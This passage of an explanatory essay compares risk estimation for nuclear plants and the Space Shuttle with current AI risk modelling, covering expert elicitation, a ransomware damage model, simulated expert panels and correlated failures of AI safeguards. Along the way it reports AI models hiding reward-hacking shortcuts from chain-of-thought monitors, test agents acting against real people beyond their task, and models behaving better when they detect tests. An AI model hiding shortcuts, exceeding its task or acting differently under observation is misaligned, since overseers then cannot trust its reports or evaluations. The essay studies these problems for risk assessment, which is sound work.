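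Less extreme estimates have been more accurate. The Shuttle engineers were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too low by a factor of 3 to 12, depending on which accidents count. Some estimates have probably been too high. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe early NASA assessments that gave very pessimistic chances of mission success, and in simulator tests, estimates of human error were too high in some cases and too low in others.

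Accident records also expose underestimates more readily than overestimates. A single accident can discredit an estimate that is too low, while one that is ten times too high may go unchallenged for a century because nothing happens. People also write more about the estimates that an accident has discredited. The records are therefore a good reason to suspect very low figures, especially those calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of many safeguards, but they don't justify raising every estimate by some standard factor.

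One industry response to the Lewis review shows how hard it was to judge in advance whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimates were too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high, and at most four times too low. If that conclusion applied to core melts, the later record suggests that the correction was in the wrong direction. The *Comparison* also concluded that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, which agrees with the Lewis reviewers' main complaint.

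### Plants improve after accidents

The main defence of low estimates for today's reactors is that past accidents reflect the risk of older reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but argues that the risk is significantly lower today. Most of the accidents happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors, and operators and regulators changed a great deal after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

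This is plausible, and an average over 60 years probably overstates the risk of a modern plant, but it is hard to say by how much. The world's reactors accumulate about 450 reactor-years a year, so ten years without core damage would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take 67 such years, and by then most of today's reactors will have closed.

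Near misses offer a faster test. Analysts take each incident in which some safeguards failed and estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If ten incidents in 10,000 reactor-years each had a 1% chance of doing so, the estimated rate is one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues applied this approach, mainly to Western reactors, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate similar to current PRA estimates.

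This is the best evidence that current estimates are roughly right, but it is not fully independent of them. The 1% in the example would come from the same kind of event tree, so an analyst who underestimates dependence will also underestimate how close each near miss came to disaster. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) compares the calculated core damage frequencies of successive generations of reactors to show how safety has improved, but this cannot confirm that the calculations are right.

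Improvements also tend to address the last accident. The fixes after Three Mile Island did not prepare Fukushima for a tsunami. And safety does not always improve with experience. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up to NASA's retrospective study, found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps instead of falling steadily with each flight, and sometimes rose, such as when NASA traded some safety margin for performance.

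## How current AI risk assessments produce their numbers

Advanced AI has not caused a catastrophe, so its assessors lack the kind of record that can eventually discredit a bad estimate for a reactor or the Space Shuttle. They work from tests of what AI systems can do, data on harm that people cause without AI, and expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of modelling "nascent" compared with the practice of other safety-critical industries, and calls the limits of expert elicitation for AI "underexplored".

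### Likelihood in broad bands

The closest adaptation of PRA is set out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation. The method starts from a system's features instead of a list of familiar concerns. These features are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or sending messages. The assessor traces the steps by which each feature could lead to harm, much as in an event tree, and also works backwards from types of harm to the features that would make them possible, as in a fault tree.

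Each scenario then gets a band for severity and a band for likelihood. A ten-level matrix turns the pair into a risk level, and a workbook collects the levels into a report card, alongside the evidence and assumptions behind them. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

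If an assessor puts the first probability at 10% to 100% and each of the other two at 1% to 10%, the product lies between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can also hide disagreement. Two assessors who chose neighbouring bands at all three steps would seem close, although their results would differ by a factor of about a thousand.

Wisakanto and colleagues defend the bands by arguing that precise probabilities need failure data, which do not exist for unprecedented events. An assessor also cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can with a power grid. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The written assumptions are therefore at least as important as the report card, because they are the only part another assessor can check.

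### One ransomware scenario from start to finish

SaferAI, another research organisation, aims to express risk in dollars of damage a year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an early pilot, linked scores on one benchmark to a single risk factor. In the full method, analysts choose scenarios, split each into factors, and estimate every factor for attackers who do not use AI. They then choose measurable signs of AI ability, ask experts how each factor would change as that ability grows, and combine the answers by simulation.

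Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them. In this scenario, criminal groups of about ten people, each with around $1 million, steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. The expected damage is

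groups × attempts per group per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The calculation resembles the one for the overfilled tank, with the attacker's steps in place of the failing safeguards, since an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

#### The estimate without AI

The starting values come from police and government reports, security companies, news coverage and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The experts' discussion mentions about 200 such groups. For the chance of success, six steps were uncertain enough to need expert estimates. The first five have starting probabilities of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, and the last, in which the victim pays, has about 30%. Multiplied together, these give 3.3%, so 1,000 attempts would bring in about 33 ransoms. At the $100,000 or so that these groups hope for on average, that is $3.3 million, not counting what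 the victims spend on recovery. (The sum leaves out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time, which would lower it somewhat.)

Some of these inputs are unstable. The model's documentation gives the example of LockBit, a ransomware organisation whose American attacks brought in an average of about $53,000 each between 2020 and 2023. After police disrupted the organisation, payouts to its affiliates averaged about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. Information about failed attacks is even harder to find, since neither attackers nor victims have much reason to publish it.

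One cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of starting values, and the team usually accepted any changes the expert proposed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model may shift a reviewer's estimates towards its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then seek agreement, though this would cost more.

#### Adding AI

The researchers used two benchmarks as proxies for AI ability. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no reliable ranking of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

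The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, they imagined attackers with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates. They then discussed their reasons in a meeting run by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and estimated everything again. Assessing this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

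The experts found the question hard to answer because an AI's ability to solve a puzzle is weak evidence that it can, for example, negotiate a ransom. Some expected an AI that was good at coding to be persuasive too, while others thought that newer training methods had weakened the link. They also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new groups. Some argued that AI would not remove the main obstacle, which is gaining the trust of an established criminal organisation.

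To estimate the risk from existing AI, the team had to place the AI on the scale of task difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to them came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, with 1 the easiest. They added these ranks to get 113. Because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

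The human experts considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the team used their answers for the hardest one with a rank of 14 or less. This task's rank is 13 in the explanation but 16 in the table of chosen tasks. If the table is right, the rule should have selected the task with rank 3, and the human estimate for existing AI assumes a more capable system than intended. "Existing" here means available in October 2025, so the estimate describes systems that are now more than a year old.

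#### Fitting and sampling

The next step turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For the chance of success at a step, the team fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups, they used a related curve called PERT, which has a minimum *a*, a peak *m* and a maximum *b*, with

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

The expert's best guess becomes the peak of the curve, and a computer adjusts the ends until the curve matches the expert's range and stated confidence. A long upper tail raises the mean well above the best guess. In an invented example, a best guess of 250 groups with fitted ends of 150 and 950 gives a mean of 350.

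The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats. Using one expert at a time means that if an expert is consistently optimistic or pessimistic, the result reflects it. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of three factors and another thinks it quadruples them. Sampling one expert at a time gives either an eightfold or a 64-fold increase, with an average of 36. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of 27, and the 64-fold increase would come up one time in eight instead of half the time.

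The method accounts for only some of the dependence between factors within one expert's answers. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the previous one succeeded, so multiplying these probabilities is valid. But SaferAI says that the model otherwise treats the factors as independent. For instance, if attacks became more profitable, more groups would probably make more attempts, but the model doesn't include this link.

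#### The result

The human panel expected damage to rise steadily as AI improved, and its uncertainty rose too. At least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean, because a few very costly outcomes pulled it up, as they did for the tank. The technical report compares means, while SaferAI's shorter public account gives medians, so readers of the two could form different impressions of the same model.

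Murray and colleagues fixed one factor at a time and measured how much the distribution of total damage changed, to see which factor contributed most to the uncertainty. All four contributed similar amounts. But the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The experts also disagreed more about quantities when the benchmark task was harder.

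Small changes still compound across the steps. An AI that raised each of the six probabilities by a fifth would almost triple the chance that the ransom is paid.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. These checks can catch carelessness, but the whole panel could still be wrong.

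The model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve, which makes the estimate too high if safeguards work or defences improve. It also omits entirely new kinds of attack, which could make the estimate too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI had not yet compared the numbers with real incidents when it published its account.

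### AI-simulated experts

A human panel would need eight weeks per scenario, or more than a year for nine scenarios done one after another. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible ones.

On the ransomware scenario, where both panels gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37. The panels' actual results for the increase in damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

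The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because one model played all five roles and so their opinions were not independent. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

Two of the nine scenarios produced the odd result that AI available in 2025 reduced the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which alone can lower a mean. For a lognormal input, lowering the 95th percentile from ten times the median to three times would cut the mean by more than half without changing the median. So at least part of the apparent benefit probably came from how the estimates were expressed.

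*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a separate test of simulated panels, had more encouraging results. In one comparison, a simulated panel agreed more closely with a human panel than two human panels did with each other. This supports using AI to save time, but it also suggests that a second human panel might have given SaferAI quite different numbers.

### Networks for setting thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain factor to the factors that depend on it, and a table giving each factor's probabilities for every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses one to calculate the damage from a particular kind of attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want to use one to decide when a risk has become intolerable.

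Most of the thresholds that AI companies had published by 2025 described a capability in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an unskilled attacker. A few included numbers. The company Magic, for example, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A Bayesian network would instead combine information about capabilities, attackers and defences to estimate the probability of harm, and update that estimate when new evidence arrived.

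Suppose, for example, that the chance of a phishing campaign causing serious harm depends on whether an AI is highly capable and whether the target's defences are weak.

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI not highly capable | 1% | 5% |
| AI highly capable | 10% | 40% |

If 30% of targets have weak defences, the average chance of harm is 2.2% if the AI is not highly capable and 19% if it is. An assessor who thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is highly capable gets an overall risk of 5.6%. If new tests raise that chance to 80%, the risk rises to 15.6% and crosses a 10% threshold. If defenders then reduce the share of weak targets to 5%, the risk falls to 9.4%.

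This is an advantage over a threshold for capability alone, which would stay crossed however much the defences improved. But somebody has to fill in the tables. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries, few of which would be based on data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The white paper uses phishing as a case study but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

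### Asking directly about catastrophe

Asking people for the final probability is much quicker. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, at 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Although the two groups had months to exchange arguments, the experts' estimates were still about six to eight times higher.

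A newer survey's results are more alarming but not directly comparable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts over several rounds in late 2025. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey included only experts, so it cannot show whether the gap with superforecasters has closed. It also covered many kinds of harm over a much shorter period.

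The 18 answers also do not give one overall probability. With exactly a 10% chance in each area, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% if the areas were independent and 10% if any catastrophe counted in all 18. The areas clearly overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" are both among them, but the published percentages do not show by how much.

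Other studies estimate narrower risks, conditional on what AI can do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a two- to fivefold rise in experts' median estimate of yearly damage, to tens of billions of dollars, but cautions that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

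#### Is it better to split the question up?

In the comments on SaferAI's account, one critic argued that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if asked directly about total damage. They could then allow for attackers investing more when attacks are profitable, defenders responding, and governments intervening. A fixed formula leaves these out, and any one of them could matter more than all the estimated steps.

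SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that some older research favours splitting a question up. An expert asked for a total may also be imagining a different scenario from everyone else. The critic answered that experts who agree on the steps but not on the total must disagree with the organiser's model, and that their agreement on the steps hides this. This seems right, and suggests collecting estimates of both the steps and the total and investigating any gap between them. SaferAI would like to do this but has not had the time or money.

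Splitting a question into premises can also introduce error. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mentions a concern, called the "multi-stage fallacy", that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces estimates that are too low, because forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If a forecaster gives each of three premises a 50% chance, the product is 12.5%. But if the first premise being true would raise the other two to 80% each, the correct estimate is 32%.

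The weakness of direct estimates, by contrast, is that readers can't see the reasoning behind them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. An explicit model would make some of those reasons visible from the start.

### Checking, combining and updating the models

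The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes the problems that 22 specialists in AI, security and risk modelling considered unsolved. They thought validation was among the least developed parts of the field. Models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't will also get harder as AI becomes part of everyday work, because there will be fewer attackers without AI to observe.

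The participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers give novices access to an AI and measure how much better they do at a task. The results could confirm or contradict the experts' estimate for one step. Modellers can also check whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking gives some confidence in the model's structure, but the model could still be wrong.

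The paper gives a related reason for caution about simulated experts. An AI estimating AI risk may share the blind spots of the systems it is judging, and a more capable one might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers.

Workshop participants came close to agreement on using several models. They expected different decisions to need different models, and many thought that comparing models built on different assumptions would be safer than trusting one. Two models might give different estimates of the damage in dollars but show the same safeguard reducing it most. Participants did not settle how to combine divergent results or how to explain them to policymakers. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, but AI risk models have no comparable track record. Models are also hard to compare when one team uses a fault tree and another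 uses a Bayesian network.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption the paper describes as rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would have to estimate each relationship. According to the paper, there is therefore a case for simpler models, because poor estimates of these relationships could add more error than they remove.

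Participants also wanted modellers to record every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Modellers could then review the affected inputs after a new attack campaign or the arrival of a much more capable AI. Participants disagreed on how often to update a model, but most preferred to respond to events rather than follow a fixed schedule alone. It is unclear who would monitor for such events, because much of the useful information, such as records of how criminals use AI services, belongs to the companies whose products are being assessed.

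The paper describes no case in which separate teams modelled the same AI system, as the ASSURANCE teams did with the ammonia store. The nearest equivalent is SaferAI's comparison of human and simulated experts, whose results differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Both panels used the same scenario, factors and starting values, so the comparison could not show how much more the results would differ if two teams each built their own model.

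## Which causes of disagreement carry over to AI

Many of the largest gaps between risk estimates for laboratories and plants came from different assumptions about the rate of human error and the dependence between failures. These assumptions should also cause many of the largest gaps for AI if the estimates multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, people build and supervise the systems, the safeguards share weaknesses, and there are too few accidents to correct a bad estimate.

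Some AI estimates don't multiply the probabilities of separate steps. A forecaster who gives a single probability of catastrophe by 2100, for example, lists no error rates to dispute. SaferAI's ransomware model does multiply probabilities, but it assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI. This is the same as giving every safeguard at the AI company a 100% chance of failing, so a careless reviewer or a weakness shared by several safeguards can't change the result. Human error and dependence between safeguards should matter much more in an estimate for a particular company's system with its safeguards in place.

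### Mistakes by the people who build and test AI

In October 2026, Google described a mistake in a training run. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of trouble. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. (A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task.)

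The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed at least these. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number missed roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change.

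This resembles a technician setting a sensor wrongly during maintenance. Nothing breaks at the time, but a safeguard is weaker when somebody needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

The case shows that such mistakes happen, but it can't be used to calculate a human error probability, because Google's figures don't include the number of chances to make the mistake. One mistake in 20 training runs would be a rate of 5%, and one in 2,000 would be 0.05%. The run was also small and not part of any released model, so it may be weak evidence of how carefully the company sets up its most important runs.

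Other failures start with a decision that looked reasonable. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a test of the agents' hacking ability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used it for actions beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

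A table of error rates for misreading a display would not help an analyst predict this. The agents also caused the harm during a test, so an assessment that starts when a company releases a model would leave it out. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the more general point that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

No published error rate seems to exist for several important tasks:

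- setting the rewards and penalties for a training run
- deciding what an agent can reach during a test
- judging whether an odd test result is a real warning
- responding to an alert from a monitor.

There is also no standard figure for how often human reviewers miss an AI's mistakes. A company could measure this by planting known mistakes in an AI's work and counting how many its reviewers catch. The result would depend on the kind of mistake and the time allowed for review, and reviewers who expect planted mistakes may look harder than usual. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques, not just human review, are "poorly understood".

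An analyst who needs a number will therefore have to guess or borrow one, as the Kansas analysts did for their respirators. If one analyst assumes that reviewers miss 2% of serious mistakes and another assumes 50%, their results could differ by a factor of 25, and neither would have much evidence that the other was wrong. The premise about people holds for AI too, and the data are worse than they were for reactor operators.

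Companies also use AI for some of the supervision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. An AI monitor's error rate is easier to measure than a person's, but the monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models in one set of multiple-choice results and 71 in another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

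Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, dependence between an AI and its monitor could increase as both improve. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A monitor could likewise miss an AI's mistake because it would have made the same one.

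These figures describe which mistake the models make, but a risk estimate depends on how likely the second model is to fail at all once the first has failed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be about 0.04. The actual number was 51, about 1,300 times as many.

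Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes:

votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

If safeguards fail equally often, φ can replace the weight *a* in THERP's dependence formula. A φ of 0.39 lies between THERP's values for moderate dependence (0.14) and high dependence (0.5).

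Kohli's result may overstate the problem. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared mistakes could therefore be defensible readings. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 13% to 34% of the panel's shortfall, depending on the dataset.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used questions whose answers a computer could check and found similar correlations of 0.38 and 0.46. On a mixed set of 480 questions, the best of 15 models was wrong 7.7% of the time, and all 15 were wrong 3.3% of the time. So the other 14 models were all wrong too on 43% of the questions the best model got wrong.

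Chen then gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would make every model appear to fail that question, so a few such errors could explain much of the excess.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested panels of three models on medical questions, which is closer to a set of three safeguards. Averaged over four panels, all three models gave the same wrong answer about 6% of the time. Letting the models look up reference material did not reduce this rate.

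Using different models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different models shared fewer failures than programs by one model, but voting gave less than half the benefit it would have given if the failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that buying from different companies is weak evidence of independence because the companies train their models on overlapping data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) says that even quite different models can fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence, just as the tank's alarm and valve relied on one sensor.

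Most of these studies measured answers to test questions or failures in code, not whether safeguards stop dangerous actions. A company might also combine different kinds of safeguard, such as a model that refuses harmful requests, an automatic filter and a human reviewer. These should share fewer weaknesses than nine models doing the same task, but the studies don't show how many fewer. The studies are therefore good evidence that safeguards shouldn't be assumed to fail independently, but much weaker evidence of how dependent their failures are.

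### Three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against harmful requests, and each fails 5% of the time. The table applies the THERP formulas to this example and adds one row for the correlation Kohli measured.

| Dependence | Chance that the next safeguard also fails | All three fail | Failures per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.0125% | 1.25 |
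| Low | 9.8% | 0.048% | 5 |
| Moderate | 19% | 0.17% | 17 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 42% | 0.89% | 89 |
| High | 52.5% | 1.4% | 138 |
| Complete | 100% | 5% | 500 |

If the safeguards are highly dependent, the probability that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.525 × 0.525, which is 110 times the result for independent safeguards. Two analysts who agree on every measured failure rate could therefore publish estimates two orders of magnitude apart because they assume different levels of dependence.

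The gap here is at most a factor of 400, compared with a million for three pumps that each fail one time in 1,000. Dependence therefore matters less for AI while its safeguards are fairly unreliable, and more as they improve. If the company cut each safeguard's failure rate to 0.5%, the estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000 under independence but only by a factor of 11 at high dependence.

Testing the safeguards in pairs would not fully determine how often all three fail together. At high dependence, any two fail together 2.6% of the time, but all three could fail together anywhere from 0.25% to 2.6% of the time, depending on whether the pairs fail on the same requests. Chen proves that, in general, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails.

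A human error can also make the safeguards fail together. If someone releases the wrong version of the software and this disables all three safeguards for 1 request in 1,000, the chance of failure rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is eight times the estimate for independent safeguards.

### Incidents without a denominator

AI failures short of a catastrophe do happen, so the premise about missing accidents is only partly true. AISI describes its own incident as one of several across the sector. Analysts could treat these as near misses, as they do with reactor incidents, but they would need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble. For now, they would also have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the chance of each incident leading to something much worse. They can therefore use incidents to correct the early steps of an estimate, such as how often an agent exceeds its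 task, long before they can correct the final probability of catastrophe.

### Where AI differs from a plant

Unlike a valve, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news report, says that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and that a model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. The tests would show a failure rate of 1%, while the rate in ordinary use would be 5%. Running more of the same tests would make the 1% figure more precise but no closer to 5%. The problem is not entirely new, since reactor crews also know when they are in a simulator.

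Misuse also differs from accidents because attackers look for the weakest point. If a safeguard fails on 5% of harmful requests, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learned of a reliable weakness could use it every time and tell others. The average failure rate then matters less than whether any request defeats all the safeguards and how hard that request is to find. Facilities face sabotage too, but both Kansas assessments left out deliberate releases, and an assessment of AI misuse can't leave out deliberate acts. Existing methods for assessing cyber risk help only partly because, according to Jackson and colleagues, they assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable.

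AI systems also change faster than plants. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models since May 2026, many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI misbehaving were weakening, some faster than expected. A detection rate measured in spring might therefore be too high by winter. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that further training or a new release can change how a model makes decisions, so its chance of failure varies over time. Plants age and get new parts, but decades of records on a type of pump remain useful when an engineer installs another one.

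Finally, nobody has a complete list of the harms AI could cause. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor or aircraft might fail, but not the ways a general-purpose AI might. This somewhat overstates what reactor analysts can do, since their lists have missed important causes of accidents. But most of those causes led to core damage, so analysts could at least work backwards from one well-defined outcome. AI has many possible bad outcomes, and according to Wisakanto and colleagues, a system may itself discover ways of failing that its designers did not foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Two teams could therefore get very different risk totals because they included different harms.

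Because of these differences, two teams may accept the same test results but disagree about whether those results apply to the system in use. This kind of disagreement was less important for plants.

### Conditions, bounds and revisions

Analysts can reply that an estimate can be useful without covering everything. They can state the estimate together with its conditions, for example that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of harmful actions provided the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. A critic can then challenge the condition separately from the number, and the company can watch for signs that the condition no longer holds.

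Analysts can also give bounds. Wisakanto and colleagues compare their broad bands to probability bounds analysis, which uses ranges instead of single values. If an analyst knows only that each of three safeguards fails 5% of the time, the chance that all three fail is between zero and 5%. The upper bound is 400 times the 0.0125% estimate that assumes independence, but it is much easier to defend because it requires no assumption about dependence. Measuring the dependence would narrow the range.

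Frequent revision deals with some of the change. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian updating (adjusting a probability as new evidence arrives) and institutions that can maintain the risk models over time. This only works if the revisions keep up with AI development. SaferAI's human panel needed eight weeks for one scenario, and a company could release a new AI model in that time.

These replies answer the objection about changing systems fairly well, but they only partly answer the one about test behaviour, because it may be hard to tell whether the condition holds. The bounds also cover only the harms that someone has listed.

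### What is easier to measure in AI

Researchers can run an AI thousands of times for little money, while the Halden study could test only 14 reactor crews. Chen reports spending about $270 on experiments with up to 67 models.

This makes dependence much easier to study than in a plant. In the example with three safeguards, a company could put 1,000 harmful test requests to all three and count how often all three fail. They should all fail on about 14 requests if dependence is high, and probably on none if the safeguards are independent. If dependence were high, the chance of seeing no such failures would be about one in a million. A short test could therefore settle a hundredfold disagreement, at least for requests like the ones in the test. The company would have to rerun the test after each update. The 1,000 requests would also have to be different, because repeating one request would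 reveal little about others.

AI systems can also leave a detailed record of what they did. Google went back to an existing training run, compared the model's reasoning at the start and the end, and checked it against a second run. Investigators of a plant accident often have to work out what the operators saw and thought, and they can't rerun the accident with one thing changed.

The same records could supply some of the missing human error rates. A company's logs may show how many training runs its staff set up, how many alerts they received and how they responded to each. Analysts could calculate a rough error rate for mistakes like Google's if the company also published how many runs it checked for them and how many it found.

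## What the estimates should be used to decide

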